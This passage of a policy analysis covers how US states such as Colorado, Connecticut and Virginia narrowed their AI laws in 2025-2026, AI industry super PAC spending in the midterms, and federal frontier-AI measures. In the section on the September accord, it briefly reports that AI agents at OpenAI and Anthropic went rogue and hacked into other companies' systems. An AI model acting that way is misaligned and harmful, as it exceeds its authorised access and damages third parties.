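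Weiser joined xAI and the department in asking the judge to suspend the case's deadlines instead of defending the law in court, since the legislature might soon replace it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), on April 27 the court barred penalties until two weeks after it ruled on a future request from xAI to block the law.

Rodriguez and three other Democrats introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. No Democrat voted against the bill at any stage, according to the Miami Herald's *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026). Polis signed it on May 14.

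### What the replacement requires

The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments. From January 1, 2027, developers must give deployers technical documents about a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Deployers must notify people when a system materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the system's role within 30 days. That person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) adds that, until 2030, the Attorney General must give a company 60 days to fix a fixable violation before taking action.

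If hiring software rejects a woman because it has the wrong employment history for her, the new law lets her find the error and have someone reconsider her application. But if the software has accurate data on every applicant and still rejects too many older ones, the pattern is easy to miss because each of them sees only their own rejection. The 2024 law would have made the employer look for this pattern. The new law doesn't, though victims can still sue under existing civil rights law if someone uncovers the discrimination.

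Polis called the replacement "a big step in the right direction", according to MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026). Rodriguez, who was much less pleased, blames technology companies' spending and says the bill responds to the Trump administration's decision to "go a different direction on regulating AI" in Woodruff's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). He privately tried to restore the impact assessments but gave up because venture capitalists and startups objected and the compromise might have collapsed.

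The dispute has since moved to Colorado's rules for implementing the new law. In October 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the state to wait at least a year after publishing final rules (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, wanted stricter rules. The draft rules kept the January start date.

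### Causes before and after the federal pressure

| Date | What Colorado's leaders did | Federal position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2024 | Polis signed SB 205 reluctantly; he, Weiser and Rodriguez promised to revise it | Biden's AI order in force |
| May 2025 | Polis and other Democrats asked for a delay to 2027 | Trump had revoked Biden's order |
| August 2025 | Legislature delayed the law to June 2026 | White House had threatened funding for states with burdensome AI rules |
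| March 2026 | Working group agreed to drop the audits | Trump's December order had criticised SB 205 by name |
| April 2026 | Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement | Justice Department had joined xAI's side |
| May 2026 | Legislature replaced SB 205 | Lawsuit paused |

Colorado's retreat began before the 2024 election, and Governor Jared Polis, the Democrat who led it, did not need Trump to persuade him. The Miami Herald reports that Polis also called for a moratorium on state AI regulation, a position the White House shared.

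The lawsuit can't have caused the main cuts either, because the working group finished its March draft before xAI sued and, according to Woodruff, SB 189 was almost identical to that draft. In the one important change, legislators made the bill stricter by cutting the time to fix a violation from 90 days to 60 and having the right to do so expire in 2030.

Trump's December order is harder to rule out, since the working group was still negotiating when he signed it. The lawsuit may also have weakened supporters of strict rules, whose one strong bargaining point was that SB 205 would take effect on June 30 if the legislature failed to agree, as it had twice before. The court removed that threat by suspending enforcement just before Rodriguez tried to bring back the impact assessments, though he might have failed anyway. As the author of the 2024 law, he had a reason to blame its defeat on companies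 and Washington instead of on its design.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) discusses the repeal alongside a May 2026 agreement among EU institutions to delay parts of the EU's AI Act. A general retreat therefore explains what happened to broad rules on how organisations use AI much better than it explains what happened to frontier safety policy.

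### Connecticut and Virginia

Connecticut's history is similar, although its Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, was even more sceptical than Polis. Rodriguez had written SB 205 with Connecticut State Senator James Maroney, who introduced an identical bill in his own state. Lamont said in spring 2024 that he would veto Maroney's bill. In 2025 the state Senate passed another version, but the House didn't take it up after Lamont again threatened a veto.

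Maroney finally made a deal with Lamont in 2026. His Senate Bill 5 passed the Senate 32 to 4 and the House 131 to 17, and it included the governor's proposals on children's use of social media and chatbots. CT Mirror (2026) reported that several House Republicans said the bill now addressed their worries about small businesses. The compromise left out risk assessments for AI in employment, requiring only disclosure, and the law doesn't address "algorithmic discrimination", according to Holland & Knight's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026).

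Connecticut and Colorado ended up with similar rules after Connecticut passed a law and Colorado lost most of its own. Connecticut's law passed five months after Trump's order, which makes it hard to argue that federal pressure was stopping Democratic states from legislating on AI, and the veto threats had been a bigger obstacle.

Virginia's Democratic legislature passed HB 2094, a bill on high-risk AI much like Colorado's, but Republican governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025, arguing that it would burden startups and discourage investment. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order but had not yet threatened states' federal funding. Youngkin's reasons were similar to those of Polis and Lamont, both Democrats, so a governor's party was a poor predictor of their opinion of these bills. Federal pressure may have had more effect in Virginia than in Colorado, because the threat to broadband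 funding helped hold back Virginia's lawmakers in 2026, after a Democrat had succeeded Youngkin.

### Why counts of AI bills say little

Judging by the total number of bills, state AI regulation seems to have grown quickly throughout this period. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, at least 45 states considered AI bills in 2024, and 31 enacted laws or adopted resolutions. In 2025, all 50 states considered AI bills, and 38 adopted or enacted about 100 measures. These totals combine Democratic-led and Republican-led states.

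But states enacted only two frontier safety laws in 2025. Most state AI laws cover other subjects, such as deepfakes, chatbots or the government's own use of AI. In spring 2026, Colorado's legislature was considering SB 189 along with bills on AI in health care, AI in psychotherapy and chatbots for minors. A count would include all four AI bills, even though the state was cutting back its most important AI law.

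Counting laws also gives very different laws equal weight. Connecticut's SB 5 is a single law that covers hiring, chatbots, social media, job training and a scheme for testing new products. It also protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026). A tally of frontier safety laws would probably leave out that provision.

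### Why the frontier laws fared better

Broad discrimination rules shrank in Colorado and Connecticut while Democrats in California, New York and Illinois enacted frontier safety laws. The most likely reason is that broad discrimination rules affect many more organisations. The heaviest frontier duties bind only a few very large developers, whereas SB 205 would have applied to employers, lenders, insurers, hospitals and schools across Colorado. Legislators will find a local hospital harder to ignore than a distant AI company. Groups representing hospitals and school executives, along with the state's technology association, testified for the replacement in May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026).

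The two kinds of law also required different amounts of new work. Leading developers already had safety frameworks, but many Colorado businesses would have had to create impact assessments from scratch. This helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic could support the Illinois law, while in Colorado startups and their investors opposed the assessments to the end.

Discrimination rules were also an easier political target for the Trump administration, which could present them as liberal ideology. It could hardly say the same of a law on pathogens and cyberattacks. This difference explains the administration's choice of target better than it explains the behaviour of Polis or Lamont, who objected to the cost for businesses.

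Colorado's 2024 law and California's SB 1047 followed similar paths. Both included a duty of reasonable care, and in both states a milder law based on disclosure took their place. Governor Polis signed Colorado's strict version and then spent two years trying to change it, while Governor Newsom vetoed California's. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, California's legislature might well have spent 2025 rewriting it.

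Illinois shows that Democrats could pass laws on both algorithmic discrimination and frontier AI. According to the Miami Herald story, the state recently amended its human rights law to prohibit discrimination by AI and to require companies to tell people when they use it. Illinois also passed the strictest frontier law. In July 2026, Maroney and two other Democratic senators in Connecticut called that frontier law "tough, bipartisan, and industry-supported" and said they wanted something similar in 2027, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Sens. Looney, Duff, and Maroney Praise Illinois Passage of Tough A.I. Law* (2026). Industry support probably appealed to them after two veto threats over bills that worried businesses.

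## Campaign money from investors and AI companies

The investors and companies that fought over frontier bills in state capitols also spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Their choice of candidates helps separate party influence from industry influence. If the tech-right coalition worked only through the Republican Party, its money should have gone almost entirely to Republicans, but if investors opposed state AI laws whoever was in office, they should have spent in Democratic contests too.

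Most of this money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. They must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but an affiliated nonprofit can keep its own donors secret. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

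### Leading the Future and its donors

Leading the Future started in August 2025, two months after New York's legislature passed RAISE and a month before Newsom signed SB 53. It wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state rules. When the group launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it would align with David Sacks's position on regulation and support Democrats and Republicans in national and state races.

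Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million to the Leading the Future network. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them. These figures come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's tracker of FEC data. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* also lists Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and the AI search company Perplexity as backers. Ron Conway, who held a fundraiser for Hochul while she was deciding on RAISE, gave $500,000 to the network's Democratic arm, Think Big. Another arm, American Mission, supports Republicans.

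The network's two leaders also come from different parties. Josh Vlasto worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, and Zac Moffatt worked on Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. Vlasto is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which helped unseat the Democratic senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, according to Fortune. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's method, which *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes as building a huge industry fund, using it to punish candidates who favour unwelcome rules, and rewarding allies in both parties.

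In April 2026 the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed finds only $80.8 million in FEC filings for the whole election cycle. Part of the difference may be money given to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors.

### Public First and its allies

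Public First formed a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation leads its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads its Republican arm, Defending Our Values. Both arms belong to the nonprofit Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety, transparency and stronger oversight.

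Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action in February 2026. According to WYSU (2026), the company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others wrote AI policy, and that the group opposed federal efforts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards. Sledge adds that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. This condition limits campaign spending less than it seems to, because the group can pay for its other work with Anthropic's money and have more of its other funds left for campaigns.

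Public First Action said in June that it had raised a total of $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Most of its donors are unknown. Anthropic's employees also gave to the super PACs, which have to name their donors. By late October, Dario Amodei had given $1 million and five colleagues had given about $2.2 million more, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

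Other groups joined the same side, including Guardrails Alliance, which is backed by technology workers and raised $11.7 million. Safety groups and individual donors had spent a total of $48 million on the elections by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). That total includes individual researchers' donations, so it isn't directly comparable with the super PAC figures.

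### Which parties the money helped

The next table shows what each network spent for and against candidates for Congress. The figures for Leading the Future come from Citation Needed. The figures for Public First are combined totals from the candidate lists in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*, up to December 1, 2026.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
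| Supporting Democrats | $10.6m | $17.9m |
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8m | $7.0m |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2m | $0 |
| Opposing Republicans | $0 | $1.4m |
| Total | $37.6m | $26.4m |

Leading the Future favoured Republicans, but more than a quarter of its money supported Democrats. Public First seems to have favoured Democrats because $15 million of its spending supported one Democrat, Alex Bores. In all other races it spent about $7 million supporting Republicans and less than $3 million supporting Democrats. In Utah, Leading the Future spent $1.1 million on the Democrat Ben McAdams, while Public First spent $1 million on the Republican Celeste Maloy.

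All of Leading the Future's spending against Democrats targeted Bores, who had written a state frontier safety law. He was the only candidate for Congress the network spent money to defeat.

### The primary in New York's 12th district

Bores entered the race for Jerry Nadler's Manhattan seat in October 2025, while RAISE was still waiting for Hochul's signature. Nadler was retiring, and the seat was so Democratic that the party's primary would in effect choose his successor. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that an early Leading the Future advertisement against Bores argued that laws like RAISE would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Leading the Future was thus attacking a Democrat in a Democratic primary with the same argument that the White House was making against such laws.

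Think Big spent $8.2 million against Bores. Groups that favour safety rules spent $19 million supporting him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). On June 23, 2026, State Assemblymember Micah Lasher won with about 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came second with about 35 percent.

Bores lost even though his defenders outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, so the investors' money may not explain his defeat. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, for whom Lasher had once worked, also spent $10 million to help Lasher. Counting that money, outside spending was nearly even, with about $18 million against Bores or for Lasher and $19 million for Bores. Lasher was the favourite anyway. Nadler and Hochul had both endorsed him, and he had been Hochul's director of policy until early 2024.

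Leading the Future's attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety rules, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in saying so, and $19 million of spending in support of Bores could explain much of his rise. But being the network's main target clearly gave Bores a national reputation.

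Both leading candidates had put their names to RAISE, a frontier safety bill, so a vote for either of them can't count as a vote against it. Lasher had co-sponsored the bill and supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios. Stan reports that he also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, he told the AI companies that he "won't be taking my cues from either of you".

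Adam Kovacevich, whose technology trade group, the Chamber of Progress, had opposed SB 53, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to expect an attack if they pushed for regulation without the industry's input, and Public First wanted them to expect support. The result didn't help either side much, because Bores lost but the winner, who will probably take the seat, had promised much the same AI policy.

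### Other contests over state AI laws

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, would have been a more obvious target than Bores when he ran for Congress in 2026. But neither Transformer's *Think Big* nor the list for Jobs and Democracy PAC includes him among its candidates. Leading the Future did not attack every legislator who wrote a frontier law, though AI investors may have spent money on Wiener's race through other groups.

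In Utah, Doug Fiefia won his June primary for the state Senate, four months after the White House called his frontier AI bill unfixable. Axios reported that he had criticised AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money during the campaign. Defying the administration did not stop Republican voters in his district from choosing him, though a local primary can depend on many other things.

Leading the Future also funded a group supporting the Republican Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. The outgoing governor, Ron DeSantis, had defended state AI laws, so the investors had much to gain from a more sympathetic successor.

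Meta was the most visible spender in races for state legislatures. It funded one committee for races in Texas and another for races in Illinois, and together they had spent $1.6 million by March 6, 2026, according to *AI PAC Independent Expenditures*. If Meta hoped to turn Illinois legislators against frontier safety rules, it failed, but it may have been more concerned about other technology bills.

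Many campaign advertisements do not mention AI, so they reveal little about what voters think of AI laws. The Texas Tribune (2026) found such advertisements in Texas, where American Mission supported Chris Gober, a former lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC. Gober won his March primary outright after the group spent $747,550 on him, but Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* notes that the race was never close.

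### The investors' caution in November

After the Bores campaign, Leading the Future became more cautious. Sledge found from FEC records and independent race ratings that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan. Supporting candidates who would win anyway can earn their goodwill, but it does little to change who sits in Congress.

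The network spent $5.2 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive November race. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

The crypto network that inspired Leading the Future also fared badly. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that crypto super PACs spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, two years after helping to remove him, but that he won. White argues that much of these groups' power in Congress comes from legislators' fear of them, and that the defeats have reduced this fear.

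Some of Leading the Future's backers seem to have had doubts before the election. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI, according to Curi. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

None of this proves that voters punished candidates for opposing AI safety rules. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more people named other factors, such as the cost of living. The question also combined frontier AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of their effects on electricity and water. Rogelberg reports that when Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance.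 *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concluded that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Democrats' success in November had larger causes, and many Republican candidates would have lost whatever they thought about AI.

### Pressure in both parties from a divided industry

The spending fits industry pressure better than a purely partisan explanation. Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for Trump's order against state AI laws, and its founders financed a campaign against the author of such a law in a Democratic primary. The founders did not need a Republican government to finance that campaign. Fairshake had already used the same method in the 2024 elections, while Biden was president, so investors might well have built a similar group for AI under a Democratic successor.

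AI and Big Tech corporations also gave much more to Leading the Future than to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports President Trump. Of the $60 million they had put into the midterms, $50.1 million went to Leading the Future and $6 million to MAGA Inc., according to Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*.

But Leading the Future had ties to the tech-right coalition. Its donors included some of the coalition's best-known investors, its policy matched Sacks's, and half of its spending on congressional races supported Republicans. The coalition could therefore influence Democratic politicians, which makes the partisan-turnover explanation harder to test in Democratic-led states. In New York, for example, the coalition's money might have helped narrow a law even though its allies held no power in Albany.

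The AI industry was also seriously divided. Anthropic funded the main opponent of a network that Brockman, OpenAI's president, had helped create. OpenAI was divided too, since it supported the Illinois law in May 2026, months after Brockman's money had helped pay for the attacks on Bores. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to the Public First super PAC in a single quarter. A legislator who wanted a frontier safety law could expect well-funded opponents and allies.

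Leading the Future did not exist when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 or when New York's legislators dropped audits from RAISE, so it could not have influenced either decision. It existed by the time California's legislators made the last cuts to SB 53, but they had already been hearing the same objections from trade groups for more than a year.

There seems to be no documented case of a legislator changing a vote on a state AI law because of this money. The closest is that one of Lapowsky's sources guessed Leading the Future had scared Hochul. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 easily while the super PACs were most active.

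The money could still have frightened some legislators out of filing bills, an effect that would not appear in roll call votes. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who gave to candidates open to regulation, told Curi that he stepped in because he feared politicians would stay silent to avoid a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless" opponent. But the politicians with the most reason to be afraid still spoke up. Fiefia said after his primary that he would continue his work on AI in the Utah Senate, and Lasher promised to regulate the investors just after they had spent $8 million against a colleague.

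## Changes in federal policy during 2026 under the same president

Trump was president throughout 2026 and his party held both chambers of Congress, so a change of party can't explain that year's considerable shift in federal AI policy. In December 2025 Trump ordered a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and six months later he invited developers to let the government test their models before release. If this shift happened because the tech-right coalition lost influence, it supports a narrow form of the partisan-turnover explanation, in which that coalition, rather than the Republican Party as a whole, caused the retreat. If it happened because of new AI capabilities and incidents, it supports neither party-based explanation.

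### Sacks's departure and the Mythos model

David Sacks revealed on March 26, 2026 that he was no longer Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. As a special government employee, he could keep working in the private sector but could work for the government for only 130 days. *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) reports that he had "used up that time" and would now co-chair the president's council of science and technology advisers. So Sacks left because he had reached the limit, not because he had lost an argument. On March 20, the White House had published the framework for overriding state laws that Trump had ordered him in December to help write.

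On April 7, twelve days after Sacks's announcement, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public for fear that hackers would misuse it, according to NTD's *Trump Postpones Executive Order on AI*. Anthropic gave access to the government and to a small group of technology companies and banks whose software supports critical infrastructure. The White House then reportedly stopped the company from adding more partners, which Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, called a kind of ad hoc licensing for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, but officials examined its wider release less closely.

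In May, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their new models before release. It already had similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Participation was voluntary, but CAISI, which Trump's officials had renamed to remove the word "safety", was now testing models from most of the leading American developers.

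### The dispute over review before release

Some of Trump's officials wanted to go much further. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying a process under which companies would release powerful models only "after they've been proven safe". He compared it to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs. Such a process would have been stricter than SB 1047, which let developers judge their own models before release. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded on social media that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

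Other officials wanted to require review only of companies that sought government contracts, according to The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*. Agencies also competed for control, and the Commerce Department defended CAISI's role against the intelligence agencies.

Under the draft order that came out of these talks, a developer could choose to give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before release, so that officials and selected partners could find and fix the software flaws the model exposed. The drafters ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, considered the draft about as modest as a federal measure on frontier AI could be.

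The White House nevertheless called off the signing on May 21, about three hours before the ceremony, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. But he phoned Trump that morning and warned that voluntary review could become licensing in practice, or that a later president could make it compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced models, also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation. Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the order.

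Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said the main reason for the cancellation was that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, Sacks may have reminded the president of what he already thought. This makes it hard to say how much of the cancellation was due to the coalition and how much to Trump himself.

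### What Trump signed in June

Trump signed the order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, described it as nearly identical to the draft Trump had shelved. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes to the section on model review: the final order added the Commerce Secretary to the consultations and cut the government's period of access from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had asked for 14 days.

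The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. The National Security Agency would run classified tests to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, said this was the first time the administration had directly engaged with evaluating frontier models before deployment.

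The shorter period matters because developers release models often. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that had opposed Utah's frontier bill, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate of two a month, 90-day reviews would leave the government with about six models under review at any time. Thirty-day reviews would reduce that to about two, a much more realistic workload, but would leave only a third of the time to find a dangerous capability.

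The June order is weaker than Biden's in the respect that matters most here, because developers can decline to take part. However, it includes direct government testing, which Biden's reporting rule did not guarantee, and it covers models based on what they can do rather than on computing power. Newsom wanted a law based on this approach to risk when he vetoed SB 1047. But the federal benchmarks are classified, while the state laws require companies to publish their safety frameworks.

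Critics objected mainly that companies could ignore the order. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, welcomed Trump's acknowledgement of the threat but said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. Brendan Steinhauser of the safety group Alliance for Secure AI said companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily".

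### Compulsory limits on one company

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, his administration imposed a compulsory measure. It used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar anyone who was not a US citizen from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic then took both models down. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, the controls effectively created a licensing regime that could eventually affect other developers.

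Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter imposing the controls. Amazon had earlier taken its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Sacks and his allies had warned that a voluntary order might lead to licensing, and the administration came close to licensing anyway through powers it already had. Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted in May that without settled rules the government would act case by case and might overreach under pressure.

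It is debatable whether this counts as frontier safety policy. The controls restricted a dangerous technology, but they sorted users by citizenship, and American criminals can misuse a model as easily as foreign criminals can. They also applied to the company that Sacks had accused of fear-mongering eight months earlier. The administration may have been more willing to coerce a company it distrusted.

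### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had gone rogue and hacked into other companies' systems. The administration responded with another voluntary measure, a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. Trump, who now wanted agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", called the pact "morally binding".

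*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that the companies promised to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as designed, and to try to keep their AI tools from breaking into other systems. These audits are broader in one way than Illinois's, which check only whether a company follows its own safety framework. Illinois can fine a company that skips its audit, but nobody can enforce the accord. State law could make the accord's promises enforceable if a developer copied them into its California safety framework, because California could then penalize the developer for breaking them.

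Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". Sacks presented it as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility", as quoted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Basu still described Sacks as a Trump adviser on AI six months after he had given up the post.

On October 4 Trump announced a four-person Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) names its leaders:

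- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence;
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management.

They report to Trump and Wiles. The membership doesn't suggest that the coalition had been pushed out. Kupor used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders helped finance Leading the Future, and Ferguson's commission had argued in July that federal rules override some state AI laws. Clayton's presence, however, fits the greater attention to national security after Mythos.

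Trump told the group to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" and to protect Americans' interests (ABC News, 2026, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*). He did not announce any power for it to stop a release or penalise a developer. In November, the Justice Department set up a task force on AI misuse as its main link to the group (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Trump's June order had likewise told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This deters criminals but places no requirement on developers whose models make the crime easier.

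### Two bills that offered safety duties in exchange for preemption

Members of Congress went further than the White House. On June 4, three Republicans and three Democrats released the Great American AI Act, the draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would bar states from regulating AI development for three years. In September, the Senate's Republican majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating a separate bill with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises Reuters' report on the bill's terms, which relied on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. The senators had not yet published any text.

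| | Obernolte-Trahan draft (House) | Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft (Senate) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with over $500m in revenue | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Main duties | Public safety frameworks; standards for audits and whistleblower protection | Duty of care to design products to prevent catastrophic risks |
| Power to block a release | None reported | Yes, with appeal to a federal court; extent undecided |
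| Maximum penalty | $1m a day | Not reported |
| State laws overridden | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of models, for three years | State AI laws; scope undecided |

Trahan's office said the House draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call. State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards, but the states would lose their own standards. The draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

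California would probably give up the least, because the draft uses almost the same revenue threshold and definition of catastrophe as SB 53, and covers internal use of models too. The draft's penalty might also be stronger. A developer that failed to publish its framework for 30 days could owe up to $30 million under the draft, but only $1 million under SB 53 if a court treated the failure as a single violation.

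Employees in New York would gain whistleblower protection that RAISE doesn't give them. But the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would probably lose its power to write further rules on how companies develop frontier models.

Illinois would have to replace the yearly audits in SB 315 with whatever the federal standard required. If a revived version of the draft took effect in January 2027, the state could not enforce its own audit rule until January 2030, so the first two years of audits, in 2028 and 2029, would not take place under state law.

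Safety groups objected to this exchange, although they liked some of the duties. Steinhauser praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation was running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state, said the bill would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. His concern is reasonable for the three years of the ban, because states would be barred from responding to a new danger and Congress might respond too slowly.

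The Senate draft is the more surprising of the two. A duty of care and a bar on dangerous releases were the core of SB 1047, and the governors of California and New York had eliminated both. Now the Republican leader of the Senate was discussing them with Cruz, who had led the Senate effort in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. The federal version could be stronger than SB 1047 because officials could block a model themselves, while California's Attorney General would have needed a court order.

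The effect on the three state laws depends on how the senators write the override. If they overrode only state rules on catastrophic risk, California, New York and Illinois would lose their disclosure laws but gain a federal safeguard of a kind that none of them had managed to enact. If they overrode state AI laws generally, rules on subjects that the federal bill doesn't cover could disappear as well. The senators also disagreed over who should run the safety tests, the question that had divided the administration in May. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

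But the talks produced no law. Cruz had already cancelled a committee session on the subject before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. By late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a modest measure on electricity costs as the only AI legislation Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms. Senators risk much less by discussing a draft with reporters than by voting, so these drafts are better evidence of a change in what Republicans would consider than of a change in policy.

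### A Democratic Congress from January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of November 3, 2026. Starting in January, they can block another moratorium, but they can't easily pass strict safety rules because overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber. If every member votes, that is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

This benefits the state laws. Trump can veto a bill that imposes federal duties but leaves those laws in place, and Democrats can block one that preempts them without imposing federal duties. If neither side gives way, SB 53 stays in force and RAISE and SB 315 take effect on schedule. Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute hopes for a compromise, and argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that the threat of a veto should push members who want heavy regulation towards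 something lighter.

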